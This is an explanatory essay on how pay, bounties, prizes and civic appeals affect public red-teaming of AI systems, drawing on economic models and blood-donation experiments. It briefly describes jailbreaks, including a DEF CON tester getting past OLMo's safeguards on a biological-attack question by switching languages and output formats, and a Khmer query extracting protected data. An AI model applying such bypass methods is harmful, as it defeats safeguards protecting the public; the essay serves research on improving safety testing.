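# Paying versus volunteering in public adversarial testing of AI systems

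## What public red-teaming is and what testers are offered

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it behave badly in order to find and report its failures. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, traces the name to the US military, which by the 1960s used the term "red team" when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for people who attack a network on its owner's behalf, and AI developers borrowed it from them. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk.

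*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. It finds that most exercises follow the same four steps. Organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can fix the system and test later ones.

Public red-teaming is adversarial testing open to people the developer does not employ. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, repeat the usual criticisms of in-house testing: the testers know too much about the system, sort harms by the developer's categories rather than those its users would choose, and are too alike. Employees test as part of their job, but outsiders need another reason, and organisers have tried wages, prizes, leaderboards and appeals to the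 public good. The choice of incentive can affect who takes part, what they look for and how carefully they record it.

### One tester's route through an exercise

In August 2024 a researcher from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) joined a two-day public exercise at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Two accounts together cover the work from start to finish. The researcher wrote CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, and the people who judged the reports, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, wrote *To Err is AI* (2024).

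AI Village, which organized the event, invited participants in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. It told them that they would learn how professionals test language models, that the model's maker would accept or reject each report, and that independent experts would help settle disputes. The event also had a $10,000 bounty pool.

Testers reached the model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, through a web page or a programming framework that could run many prompts automatically. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. The CSET researcher started with a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the safeguards miss it. A direct question about a biological attack failed, but switching between languages and output formats got an answer. The researcher wrote a report, added some statistics after the judges suggested improvements,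 and received a bounty.

Statistics matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad answer proves little. OLMo came with a model card, a public document that describes a model's abilities and limits. According to the card, OLMo would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If a tester asks 100 such questions and the model answers five instead of refusing, the result is consistent with the card. Twenty answers would point to a flaw, meaning a reproducible way in which the system fails or causes harm.

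Triage means sorting reports into valid, duplicate and worthless ones. McGregor and colleagues checked whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card, starting with the checks that took the least effort. The 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the judges sent most back at the first stage, usually because the tester had shown another instance of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure.

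On the second day, the CSET researcher tested OLMo on legal advice, which the model card did not cover. When asked to summarise laws that did not exist, OLMo invented their contents. The researcher submitted a report with eight such prompts and was told that it was close to earning a larger bounty but needed twenty. The researcher continued, citing both the money and the personal encouragement as reasons, and the longer report won the grand prize for the best single submission. In response, the model card was changed to warn that OLMo was no substitute for a qualified professional. Changes to the models themselves had to wait for later versions.

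Most testers don't have judges on site to review what they find. Someone who comes across a flaw at home may not know where to report it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduces a system that lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. When the system launched in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports.

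### The offers

Flat pay is a fixed sum for taking part or for time worked, regardless of what the tester finds. An in-house red-teamer's salary is the clearest example. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed past exercises in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found fixed payments as well as prize money and appeals to contribute to safety.

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each unit of work. The DEF CON judges came close to one when they offered $50 for any interesting single prompt. Testers could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the reward, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. They kept a $500 reward for demonstrating a more general failure.

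A prize contest pays only the best-ranked or first successful participants. For example, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, gave prizes to the top three individuals in English and to the top participants from each country in the regional languages (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

A bounty is a payment for each accepted report, usually larger for more serious flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. One category covers text planted by an attacker that hijacks a user's AI agent, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time. Programs called bounties can also have different rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is mainly a prize contest, with $25,000 reserved for the first person to find a single prompt that defeats the safeguards on all five of its biology questions. Some smaller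 awards are discretionary, but testers who succeed later have no claim to the $25,000.

Public credit is recognition under a name or pseudonym. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, published the top ten of a challenge it held with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five testers had tied on 924 successful attacks, and speed decided their order. (Each rank carried a cash prize as well.)

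Organisers who use a civic framing present the work as a contribution to public safety, science or democratic oversight. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence looked for people to help evaluate AI office software. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that anyone in the country could join the first round. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom organised the exercise, describe broad recruitment as a way to bring AI governance into the public sphere. The exercise enrolled 457 people.

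Some people test AI systems without being offered anything. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who attack language models, including "leisure" red-teamers who did it as a game or to expose risks. Many also mentioned the social credit that comes from a popular post. Unpaid testers may therefore still benefit, and an organiser who offers them nothing is competing with whatever they could get by posting the same discovery online.

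Real events combine these offers. The event at DEF CON offered cash and a grand prize, and it handled submissions through Bugcrowd, a platform where a good record gives testers access to further bug-reporting work. The organisers also opened by jokingly announcing that the hackers would fail.

### What a good exercise produces

Four outcomes matter in judging an offer: effort, diversity, coverage and care.

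Effort is how hard people test: the hours they put in, the number of attempts they make, and their willingness to continue after a dozen refusals. In *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that red-teaming should measure how difficult it is to draw unwanted behaviour out of a system, using money spent or testers' skill as a rough gauge of the effort required. On that view, a test reveals very little about the system if bored testers find nothing.

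Tester diversity is variety in testers' backgrounds, languages and skills, and finding diversity is variety in the flaws they report. In the 2026 challenge in Singapore, one participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, while one simple question in Khmer worked immediately, which suggests why testers' languages matter. But a varied group can still report similar flaws. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams short of time tended to stick to risks that were easy to attack successfully.

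Coverage is the share of the possible kinds of flaw that an exercise has examined, whether or not testers found any. If an organiser lists 20 kinds of flaw and testers seriously try eight, coverage is 40 percent, even if testers report flaws of only three kinds. The figure depends on the list and on what organisers ask for, since, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues point out, instructions limit the harms that an exercise can reveal.

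Care is the effort a tester puts into checking, reproducing and documenting a finding. A lack of care is easy to recognise. For example, when McGregor and colleagues spot-checked the data behind several submissions, they found it did not support the testers' arguments.

Two measures from statistics make care easier to discuss. Precision is the share of reports that are true. Recall is the share of the real flaws that testers found. Imagine a system with 50 real flaws and two exercises:

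| | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 20 |
| True reports | 60 | 18 |
| Different flaws among them | 30 | 18 |
| Precision | 60/200 = 30% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Recall | 30/50 = 60% | 18/50 = 36% |
| Triage time at 30 minutes a report | 100 hours | 10 hours |

Exercise A found 12 more flaws than exercise B but took 90 more hours of reading. Whether the extra reading was worthwhile depends on what the extra flaws are. It was worthwhile if one of them would help somebody make a weapon, but if they are all variations on rude language, the organiser would have done better with B. An offer that rewards volume will tend to produce results like A's, and one that penalises false reports will tend to produce results like B's.

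Organisers can calculate precision once triage is over. Recall is harder to calculate because it requires the total number of flaws, which is known only in an invented example such as the one with 50. Rehse and colleagues note that testing can never completely rule out unwanted behaviour, given the number of possible inputs. A partial remedy is to have two groups test independently and count the flaws that both find. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the groups have found 25, so their estimated recall is about 83 percent. The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both groups concentrate on the same easy flaws, the overlap grows, the estimated total shrinks and recall looks better than it is.

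### Why "paid or unpaid" is several questions

Rewards for testers have been rising. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* on the new maximum payout in the company's bug bounty, which applies to exceptional critical findings. Results obtained with $50 rewards may not hold for rewards this large.

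Paid testers also differ in how much their pay depends on results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two groups of testers. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus tied to how much risk they demonstrate, while members of the public in a bug bounty receive money only when an attack succeeds. A contractor can spend a week on an unpromising idea and still earn a wage, but a bounty hunter who does the same may earn nothing, which is a reason to stick to attacks that have worked before. Rehse and colleagues propose that rewards rise with both the harm and the novelty of a finding, so that testers have a reason to look beyond well-known weaknesses.

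What testers are offered also affects who takes part. Applicants to the biology programme must give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. The agreement probably deters people who test for public credit, however large the reward. DEF CON, a convention in Las Vegas, draws people who can afford the trip and like breaking into things, and most submissions there were attempts to get past the safeguards. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they could judge all the reports only because the hackers had such similar experience.

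Different offers attract different testers, so counting the flaws found at a paid event and an unpaid one does not show how pay affects each tester's work. Suppose that experienced testers find four flaws a day and beginners find one, with or without pay. A paid event that attracts equal numbers of each averages 2.5 flaws per tester per day. An unpaid event that attracts one experienced tester for every nine beginners averages 1.3. The whole difference is a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who took part. Now suppose that payment also makes testing less enjoyable, so that everyone at the paid event finds a fifth fewer flaws. The paid average falls to 2.0, which is still well above 1.3, so the comparison does not reveal the harm to motivation.

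Red-teaming events differ in pay, models, time limits and instructions, and organisers often select participants. After the 2024 exercise with 457 enrolled participants, Humane Intelligence drew the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. If that team found more flaws per person, the reason could be the setting or its members' greater skill.

An experimenter can separate motivation from selection with two designs. To isolate motivation, the experimenter recruits everyone with the same invitation and, once people have agreed to take part, chooses at random who gets paid. The paid and unpaid groups then differ in makeup only by chance. To isolate selection, the experimenter sends out different invitations but gives everyone who joins the same deal, preferably the most generous one advertised, since people who lose a promised payment may resent it.

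An organiser who only wants more flaws found might not care how higher pay achieves this, unless they are changing the offer for existing testers. If higher pay works by attracting experts, paying existing volunteers more will cost money but yield few additional flaws.

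## What theory predicts about pay, care and coverage

The simplest prediction is that higher pay leads to more testing, because it makes another hour of work more worthwhile for a tester. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) cites ample evidence for this from ordinary workplaces, but also cases in which people helped less once they were offered a reward. Psychologists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that could explain the difference. A reward can change how much testers enjoy the work, what onlookers think of them, how they divide their time, and where testers as a group look for flaws.

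### Rewards that feel like control

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which explains motivation by three needs: to choose one's own actions, to be good at them and to feel connected to other people. An activity that meets these needs is satisfying without any reward. Cognitive evaluation theory, a branch of self-determination theory, predicts that people lose interest in such an activity when they feel controlled by a reward, because they start to see the reward as their reason for doing it. They may keep their interest or even gain some if they take the reward as recognition of their competence.

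On this theory, the terms of a payment can matter more than its size. Suppose one organiser pays a tester $500 to work through 100 prescribed prompts by Friday, with a supervisor checking progress. Another lets testers attack whatever they like, then gives $500 to the author of an impressive report and explains what made it good. The first payment is likely to weaken the tester's interest, while the second may strengthen it. Most real offers fall in between. A bounty leaves testers free to choose their hours and methods, but the organiser decides which findings qualify. At DEF CON, the judges who told the CSET researcher about the larger bounty also offered encouragement.

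Interest matters in red-teaming because so many attempts fail. A curious tester may follow up an odd answer that has no obvious value, while someone who works only for the money has a reason to drop it. Rewards that feel controlling should therefore harm persistence and originality more than routine work such as running a list of prompts. They can do little to reduce interest among people who already find the work dull.

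An organiser also has to weigh any lost interest against the extra effort that money buys. *Agency Theory and Intrinsic Motivation* (2007), a discussion of performance pay in companies, describes the worst case, in which the loss is so large that an employer does worse with an incentive contract than without one. In psychological theory, the loss depends on how much interest the testers had and how controlling the reward feels, so this outcome is not inevitable.

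### What an offer of money reveals

A reward can also change what people believe about a task. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) consider a manager, teacher or parent who knows more than the worker or child about the task or that person's ability. A worker who is offered a bonus may infer that the task is unpleasant or that the manager doubts the worker can do it. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such incentives motivate people only weakly in the short run and discourage them in the long run.

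A volunteer may not know whether a testing session will be slightly dull or upsetting. If they would accept the dull session for $10 and the upsetting one for $60, and think the two are equally likely, the expected burden is $35. The organiser then offers $20. If the volunteer reasons that nobody would pay for a pleasant task, and concludes that the session must be upsetting, the expected burden rises to $60, or $40 after the payment. The session is now less attractive than it was without pay, and the organiser would have to offer more than $25 to reverse that.

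This can happen only if the organiser knows something the tester does not. In their 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole note that the earlier model suits schools and supervised work but not giving blood or voting. Public red-teaming includes people in both positions. A newcomer may not know what it is like to spend an afternoon trying to get a chatbot to produce abuse. An experienced hacker knows, and would probably take a large bounty as a sign that the system is hard to break.

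The 2006 model deals with beliefs about the person who helps. Volunteers often like to appear generous, and payment gives onlookers another explanation for what they did. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. In the model, each person chooses a level of contribution, a, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + x·γ_a·E(v_a given a, y) − x·γ_y·E(v_y given a, y)

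| Term | Meaning | Example in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| a | How much the person contributes | Hours of testing |
| v_a | How much the person values contributing for its own sake | Concern for AI safety |
| y | The reward for each unit contributed | Pay per hour |
| v_y | How much the person values money | Need for extra income |
| C(a) | The cost of contributing | Time, effort and boredom |
| x | How visible the contribution is | High for a public leaderboard |
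| γ_a | How much the person wants to appear public-spirited | Pride in being a volunteer |
| γ_y | How much the person wants to avoid appearing greedy | Embarrassment about taking money |
| E(v_a given a, y) | Onlookers' estimate of v_a, once they know the contribution and the reward | "She must really care about this" |
| E(v_y given a, y) | Their estimate of v_y from the same facts | "He must be in it for the money" |

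The first term in the sum is the direct benefit of contributing, C(a) is the cost, and the remaining terms concern image. The onlooker can also be the tester's later self, since people remember what they did more easily than why they did it. Payment can then spoil a volunteer's self-image even if nobody else hears of it.

A long day of unpaid testing is a good sign that someone cares about the cause. Pay weakens that sign, because the tester may instead need the money. Bénabou and Tirole calculate the size of this effect, assuming that public spirit and desire for money vary independently and each follow a bell curve. The credit that an extra hour earns for public spirit is then multiplied by 1/(1 + θ²y²), where y is the rate of pay and θ is the spread in people's desire for money divided by the spread in their public spirit.

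One of the paper's charts assumes that people care a great deal about appearing public-spirited and not at all about appearing greedy, with θ set at 0.2. The average contribution, in arbitrary units, is then 4 + 3y + 44/(1 + 0.04y²), where y is the reward. Without a reward it is 48, of which 44 comes from concern for image. A reward of 5 raises the direct motive from 4 to 19 but halves the image motive to 22, so the total drops to 41. The total does not return to 48 until the reward is close to 13, and at 15 it is about 53. An organiser comparing pay with no pay would therefore conclude that pay reduces contributions if the reward was 5 and increases them if it was 15.

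If people worry about looking greedy, contributions can drop sharply as soon as any reward is offered, even a small one. A reward is small here if it is only slightly more than the value of the person's time, such as $150 for a day when a tester would otherwise have earned $140.

Pay also changes who takes part. It attracts people with a high v_y and can put off some of those who came to do good, so the makeup of the group may change while its size stays the same. This is not necessarily a loss, because a high v_y may reflect a low income, and the newcomers could include people who cannot afford to work unpaid.

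An organiser could try to protect volunteers' image by offering publicity instead of cash. In the model, greater visibility generally encourages good deeds, but some people want attention more than others, and onlookers may begin to suspect that everyone on the leaderboard is taking part to get it. Letting testers refuse the money does not always help either, because a conspicuous refusal can look like showing off.

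The model does not cover the many red-teamers who care more about appearing skilled than generous. A bounty that few people win is evidence of skill, so the money may improve these red-teamers' image. Payment should therefore do more harm at an event that presents testing as a civic duty than at a hacking contest. Experimenters have tested the image mechanism on donors and volunteers.

### Paying for what the organiser can count

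Pay may lead testers to do the wrong work even if it doesn't weaken their motivation. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The same problem arises in a factory that pays by the piece if it can count the items but cannot easily judge their quality.

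In the model, pay is a fixed sum plus a rate multiplied by measured output. The worker divides one pool of attention among several tasks, so when one task is rewarded, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point. Someone on a fixed wage will therefore do some work and, up to that point, will divide it among the tasks as the employer asks.

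Red-teamers both search for flaws and check them, but only the searching is easy to count. Suppose a tester is happy to work eight hours and will work ten if the pay depends on results. In an hour, the tester can either find two possible flaws or check and document two. Half of the possible flaws turn out to be real, and nobody can reproduce a flaw without the tester's notes.

| Offer | Hours searching | Hours checking | Reports | Usable reports |
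|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, with a request to split the day evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $50 for each report submitted | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| $200 for each report accepted | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At $50 a report, a tester earns $100 for an hour of searching. An hour of checking earns nothing and removes a report that would have earned $50. The tester works two hours longer than on a flat wage and produces nothing of use. Each of the two kinds of reward for reports costs the organiser $1,000, but only the second makes checking worthwhile.

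Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when an essential task cannot be measured. In their example, a homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention away from these. The result holds even if the builder does not mind an uncertain income.

The result holds only if the tasks compete for attention. If doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the first can help both. This may be true of some red-teaming, because repeating a jailbreak with small changes is a good way to learn why it works and to find the next one. Copying out settings and filling in forms has no such benefit, so documentation will probably be neglected first.

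A bounty for accepted reports solves the problem in the table, but it doesn't pay for testing that finds no failures. A tester who asks a model 40 questions about self-harm in Swahili and gets 40 safe answers earns nothing, even though the work improved coverage. The bounty gives that tester no reason to write up the result, so somebody else may repeat the work. An organiser who pays by the hour can ask for a record of what testers tried.

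Another solution is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should group tasks by how easy they are to measure and offer strong incentives only to people doing the easily measured ones. In red-teaming, searchers could earn bounties while checkers earn a wage. If searchers on bounties also judged their own success, they would in effect decide their own pay. Rehse and colleagues recommend a similar separation, and note that companies have often asked red-teamers to judge their own success.

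### How a crowd divides its search

Careful, motivated testers can still leave most of a system unexamined if they all look in the same place. A simple model divides the possible flaws into regions, such as dangerous medical advice or leaks of private data, with one flaw in each. If p_i is the probability that a tester probes region i and finds its flaw, then n testers choosing independently all miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of regions covered is the sum of this last probability over all regions.

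Suppose there are ten regions and each tester probes one. Testers who like jailbreaks might choose a favourite region with probability 0.55 and each of the other nine with probability 0.05. Testers who spread themselves evenly choose each region with probability 0.1.

| Crowd | Chance of covering the favourite | Chance of covering each other region | Expected regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten testers who favour one region | nearly 1 | 0.40 | 4.6 |
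| Ten testers spread evenly | 0.65 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| Twenty testers who favour one region | nearly 1 | 0.64 | 6.8 |

Doubling the lopsided crowd covers only slightly more than persuading the original ten testers to spread out. At $200 a tester, the extra ten people cost $2,000, and most of them go to a region that somebody was almost certain to cover anyway. The evenly spread crowd also duplicates some work, because its members cannot see where the others are looking. If the organiser assigned each of the ten testers a different region, they would cover all ten regions.

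The example assumes that anyone who probes a region finds its flaw. If each probe succeeds only half the time, ten testers with lopsided choices find about 3.0 flaws, and ten evenly spread testers find about 4.0. Some overlap is useful then, since a second tester may find what the first missed. The formula also assumes that testers choose independently. People who copy a popular jailbreak from social media do not choose independently, so their coverage will be lower than the formula implies.

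Regions also differ in importance. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, weight each region by its value and ask how to reward searchers who choose the same one. They had in mind both foraging animals and foundations trying to steer researchers towards neglected topics. Each searcher picks one region without knowing what the others will do. Coverage is best when a searcher alone in a region gets the region's full value and searchers who share one get nothing.

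Two testers must each choose between a region worth $1,000 and one worth $400. If they split the reward when they choose the same region, both will choose the first, because half of $1,000 is more than $400, and nobody will examine the second. If they get nothing when they choose the same region, each does best to choose the first about 71 percent of the time, and there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of them examines the second. The expected value covered rises from $1,000 to about $1,114.

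An ordinary bounty pays whoever reports a flaw first. If two testers are equally fast, each has an even chance of the full reward, which on average is the same as splitting it. First-come payment therefore leaves testers searching for the same flaws more than a rule that pays only for unique findings. But under the stricter rule, testers may resent earning nothing for a real flaw because a stranger also found it. The rule may also leave too little overlap between testers' findings for organisers to estimate how many flaws remain.

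Rehse and colleagues propose a bonus for novelty, which is a milder way to spread testers out because the organiser need not tell each one where to look. Experimenters have since tried such bonuses on language models. The same proposal also offers higher rewards for more harmful flaws, which could have the opposite effect. If testers know which flaws pay most, they all have a reason to look for those.

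### Bigger prizes and bigger crowds

Whether a larger reward improves coverage also depends on how many people it attracts and how they react to one another. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models an organiser who invites a group of people to look for a single object, such as a software vulnerability. They all know the prize, but each knows only their own cost of searching. If several find the object, one of them wins the prize at random.

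People search only if doing so costs them less than the prize multiplied by their chance of winning it. That chance is the probability that someone finds the object divided by the expected number of searchers. If the prize is $1,000, the probability that someone finds the object is 0.8, and four people are expected to search, then taking part is worth $200, and anyone whose time costs more than that will not search. This threshold rises with the prize and falls as more people are invited.

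More invitations can therefore make success less likely. In one example, searching costs almost everyone nearly the full value of the prize. Two invited people have a 31.1 percent chance of finding the object, but four have a 29.2 percent chance, because the competition discourages more searching than the newcomers add. The chance starts to rise again with the fifth person. Gersbach and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the object is hard enough to find, since a rival is then unlikely to find it first.

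Even a huge crowd may fail to find the object. In another example, the lowest search cost anyone has is a quarter of the prize, and each person who searches has an even chance of finding the object. The probability that someone finds it is 48 percent with ten people, 74 percent with 100 and 79 percent with 2,000, and it stays below 80 percent however many people there are. If everyone's cost is lower by a quarter of the prize, so that some people's costs are close to zero, the probability with 100 people is 99 percent. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that people with such low costs may be searching partly out of interest or for their reputation.

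In these two examples, if the prize made searching less enjoyable for everyone by an amount worth a quarter of the prize, a group of 100 people would go from near-certain success to failing about one time in four.

In this model, a single prize attracts more searchers than the same sum split into several, although the organiser may prefer to split it after accounting for the cost of paying out. The model fits a contest for one universal jailbreak fairly well, but it is less useful for an exercise meant to find many kinds of flaw, where a single large prize would draw people to the same target.

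*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race between ethical and malicious hackers to find a severe flaw. Each hacker chooses how hard to search, and only the first to find a flaw benefits. An ethical hacker's effort equals K(r + p)/((n + m)c), where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains, r is the value of recognition, p is the bounty, n and m are the numbers of ethical and malicious hackers, and c reflects how burdensome effort is. Doubling the total number of hackers therefore halves each ethical hacker's effort. If the bounty is $8,000 and recognition is worth $2,000, doubling the bounty raises that effort by 80 percent.

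For this reason, a company that runs a private programme should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects. The formula gives about five experts for ten attackers and about ten for twenty. A smaller group also produces fewer duplicate reports to sort through. These figures do not apply to every kind of AI flaw, because a race with attackers reasonably describes jailbreaks and stolen data but not a chatbot's bad legal advice, which nobody is trying to exploit.

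In the model, once severe flaws offer a better return, experts work only on those and leave minor flaws to less skilled testers. A company that raises only its top bounty may therefore get more work on the most dangerous flaws and less on everything else. In an extension of the model, Gal-Or and colleagues add a selection effect, in which higher bounties can also attract more skilled people.

Organisers can also plant bugs deliberately, which *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes as a way to make bug bounties more effective. In AI red-teaming, organisers would know how many flaws they had planted, so they could also measure what share of those the testers found.

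### Telling the mechanisms apart

If an organiser starts paying testers and the number of different, usable flaws per tester falls, any of the mechanisms could be responsible. The testers' logs are the first place to look. If people work as long as before but spend less time checking, the organiser is paying for the wrong thing, and paying only for reproducible reports should restore the checking. If each tester finds as many real flaws as before but more of them are duplicates, assigning people to different regions should fix the overlap.

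If people put in less effort, the cause is more likely to be motivation or competition. Competition is easy to test by varying the number of rivals while keeping the expected payment the same. To test whether testers worry about their image, an experimenter could pay some publicly and others in secret. A drop in effort only among those paid publicly would suggest that they do. To test whether pay makes the task look unpleasant, the experimenter could announce that a lottery decides who gets paid. The lottery result contains no information about the task, so the drop should vanish if that was the cause.

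Self-determination theory would predict a drop that persists even with secret payments and a lottery, especially if the drop is larger when payment comes with deadlines and supervision than when it comes with praise. The experimenter should then stop paying and keep observing the testers. Those who have lost interest should do less than people who were never paid, while those who were chasing a piece rate should return to their earlier behavior. Damage to self-image is harder to rule out as an explanation, because secret payments can cause it too.

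The economic models disagree about whether cash weakens the effect of public credit. Gal-Or and colleagues add the value of recognition to the bounty, so credit should raise effort by the same amount with or without cash. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, cash makes credit for generosity less valuable. An experiment with four groups of testers, who receive cash, credit, both or neither, would settle the disagreement. If credit adds less effort among testers who also receive cash, a bounty programme that adds a leaderboard will not get the full benefit of both.

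## Experiments on whether payment displaces willingness to help

Paying volunteers may reduce how many people help, how hard each person tries, or the quality of their work. Experiments have rarely measured all three together. Trials with blood donors mostly measure turnout, and laboratory experiments mostly measure the points scored by people already taking part. Journal refereeing is the closest match to careful red-teaming, and studies of it have tracked how many experts agree to review, how fast they work and how good their reports are.

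### Paid blood donors

The debate began in 1970 with *The Gift Relationship*, in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared the mostly paid blood supply of the United States with the unpaid supply of the United Kingdom. As *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) points out, Titmuss predicted that paid blood would cost more per unit, and that it would be less safe because a paid donor has a reason to hide an illness. Later writers often credit him instead with predicting that payment would reduce the amount of blood donated. Applied to red-teaming, his prediction about safety is that payment would make testers less careful.

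Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested the popular version of the claim on 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, who were not yet donors. To become donors, the students first had to take a bus to a hospital for a health examination, which took about half an hour including the journey. The experimenters randomly divided them into three groups, offering the first nothing and the second 50 kronor, then worth about $7. Students in the third group could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

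In the unpaid group, 43 percent agreed to the examination, compared with 33 percent of those offered money and 44 percent of those who could give the money away. With so few students, chance could explain differences of this size. The differences were larger among women, at 52, 30 and 53 percent, and chance is less likely to explain them. About a third of the men agreed in each group.

The effect of the charity option is hard to explain if payment only makes helping less enjoyable. Anyone who took the 50 kronor could have given it to charity afterwards, so the option added only a visible way to refuse the money. Mellström and Johannesson therefore favour Bénabou and Tirole's explanation, in which payment makes it harder for donors to look generous. But they had not designed the experiment to compare men and women, and Niza and colleagues note that larger studies did not find the same difference.

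Niza and colleagues also pooled five randomised trials of cash, vouchers or gifts as rewards. The odds of donating were 22 percent higher with a reward, but the data were consistent with anything from a 9 percent decrease to a 63 percent increase. They concluded that rewards had no effect. A more cautious reading is that the trials ruled out a large drop in donations but not a sizeable rise.

The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2013 review, which included some of their own trials. They looked at 19 rewards that blood services had actually offered donors, from T-shirts to a paid day off work. According to Macis, 18 of the 19 increased donations, and the exception was a free cholesterol test. This count doesn't measure how large the increases were, but 18 increases out of 19 would be very unlikely if rewards usually put donors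 off.

Macis suggests several reasons why the field trials contradict earlier surveys and laboratory studies. The donors did not know they were in an experiment, so they may have worried less about how others saw them. The blood services also presented the rewards as thanks, whereas many earlier researchers had asked about cash payments. Finally, what people say about rewards can differ from how they respond to them, as with free health checks, which were among the most popular rewards in surveys.

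The value of the reward matters too. In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues tested all three incentives in Argentina, and only the more valuable economic rewards increased blood donations. In Italy, a paid day off work led to a 40 percent rise in annual donations, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*.

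Some of the donations at a rewarded blood drive would have happened anyway. *Rewarding Altruism* describes a trial with nearly 100,000 people, in which some donors moved from other drives to the ones with rewards. Others changed the timing of their donations, so donations dipped briefly after the rewards ended. Total donations still rose, partly because donors brought other people along. A paid red-teaming event will probably also attract testers who would have reported flaws elsewhere for free, so its attendance figures will overstate what the money achieved. A dip after the event would not prove that payment had damaged anyone's motivation, since testers may have just done their testing earlier.

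Few trials have tested Titmuss's worry about safety, and they have given it less support than his critics once feared. In one that Niza and colleagues reviewed, staff rejected 0.12 percent of donations where the service had advertised gift cards and 0.14 percent where it had not. In another, staff rejected more donations when the service offered free cholesterol tests, possibly because the tests appealed to people with health problems. Macis points out that donors typically received their reward for turning up, whether or not they could give blood, so they had less reason to lie about their health. Paying testers for attending also gives them less reason to lie, but paying a bounty for each accepted report brings back the temptation that concerned Titmuss.

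### Very small payments

People who turn up can still refuse to make an effort. In *Pay Enough* (1998), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 45-minute, 50-question test, mostly on reasoning and calculation. Every student received 60 shekels for attending (about $17 at the exchange rate given by Rydval and Ortmann in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*). Some could also earn money for each correct answer, starting at a tenth of a shekel (about three cents).

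Gneezy and Rustichini ran a second experiment with 90 pairs of high-school students who collected money for charity door to door. The experimenters told every pair that the amounts would be made public, and promised some pairs a share of what they collected.

| Task | Pay for results | Average result | Little or no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | None | 28.4 correct | 6 of 40 students scored below 16 |
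| Test | 0.1 shekel per correct answer | 23.1 correct | 11 of 40 |
| Test | 1 shekel per correct answer | 34.7 correct | None |
| Test | 3 shekels per correct answer | 34.1 correct | None |
| Collection | None | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 pairs collected nothing |
| Collection | 1 percent of the total | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 |
| Collection | 10 percent of the total | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 |

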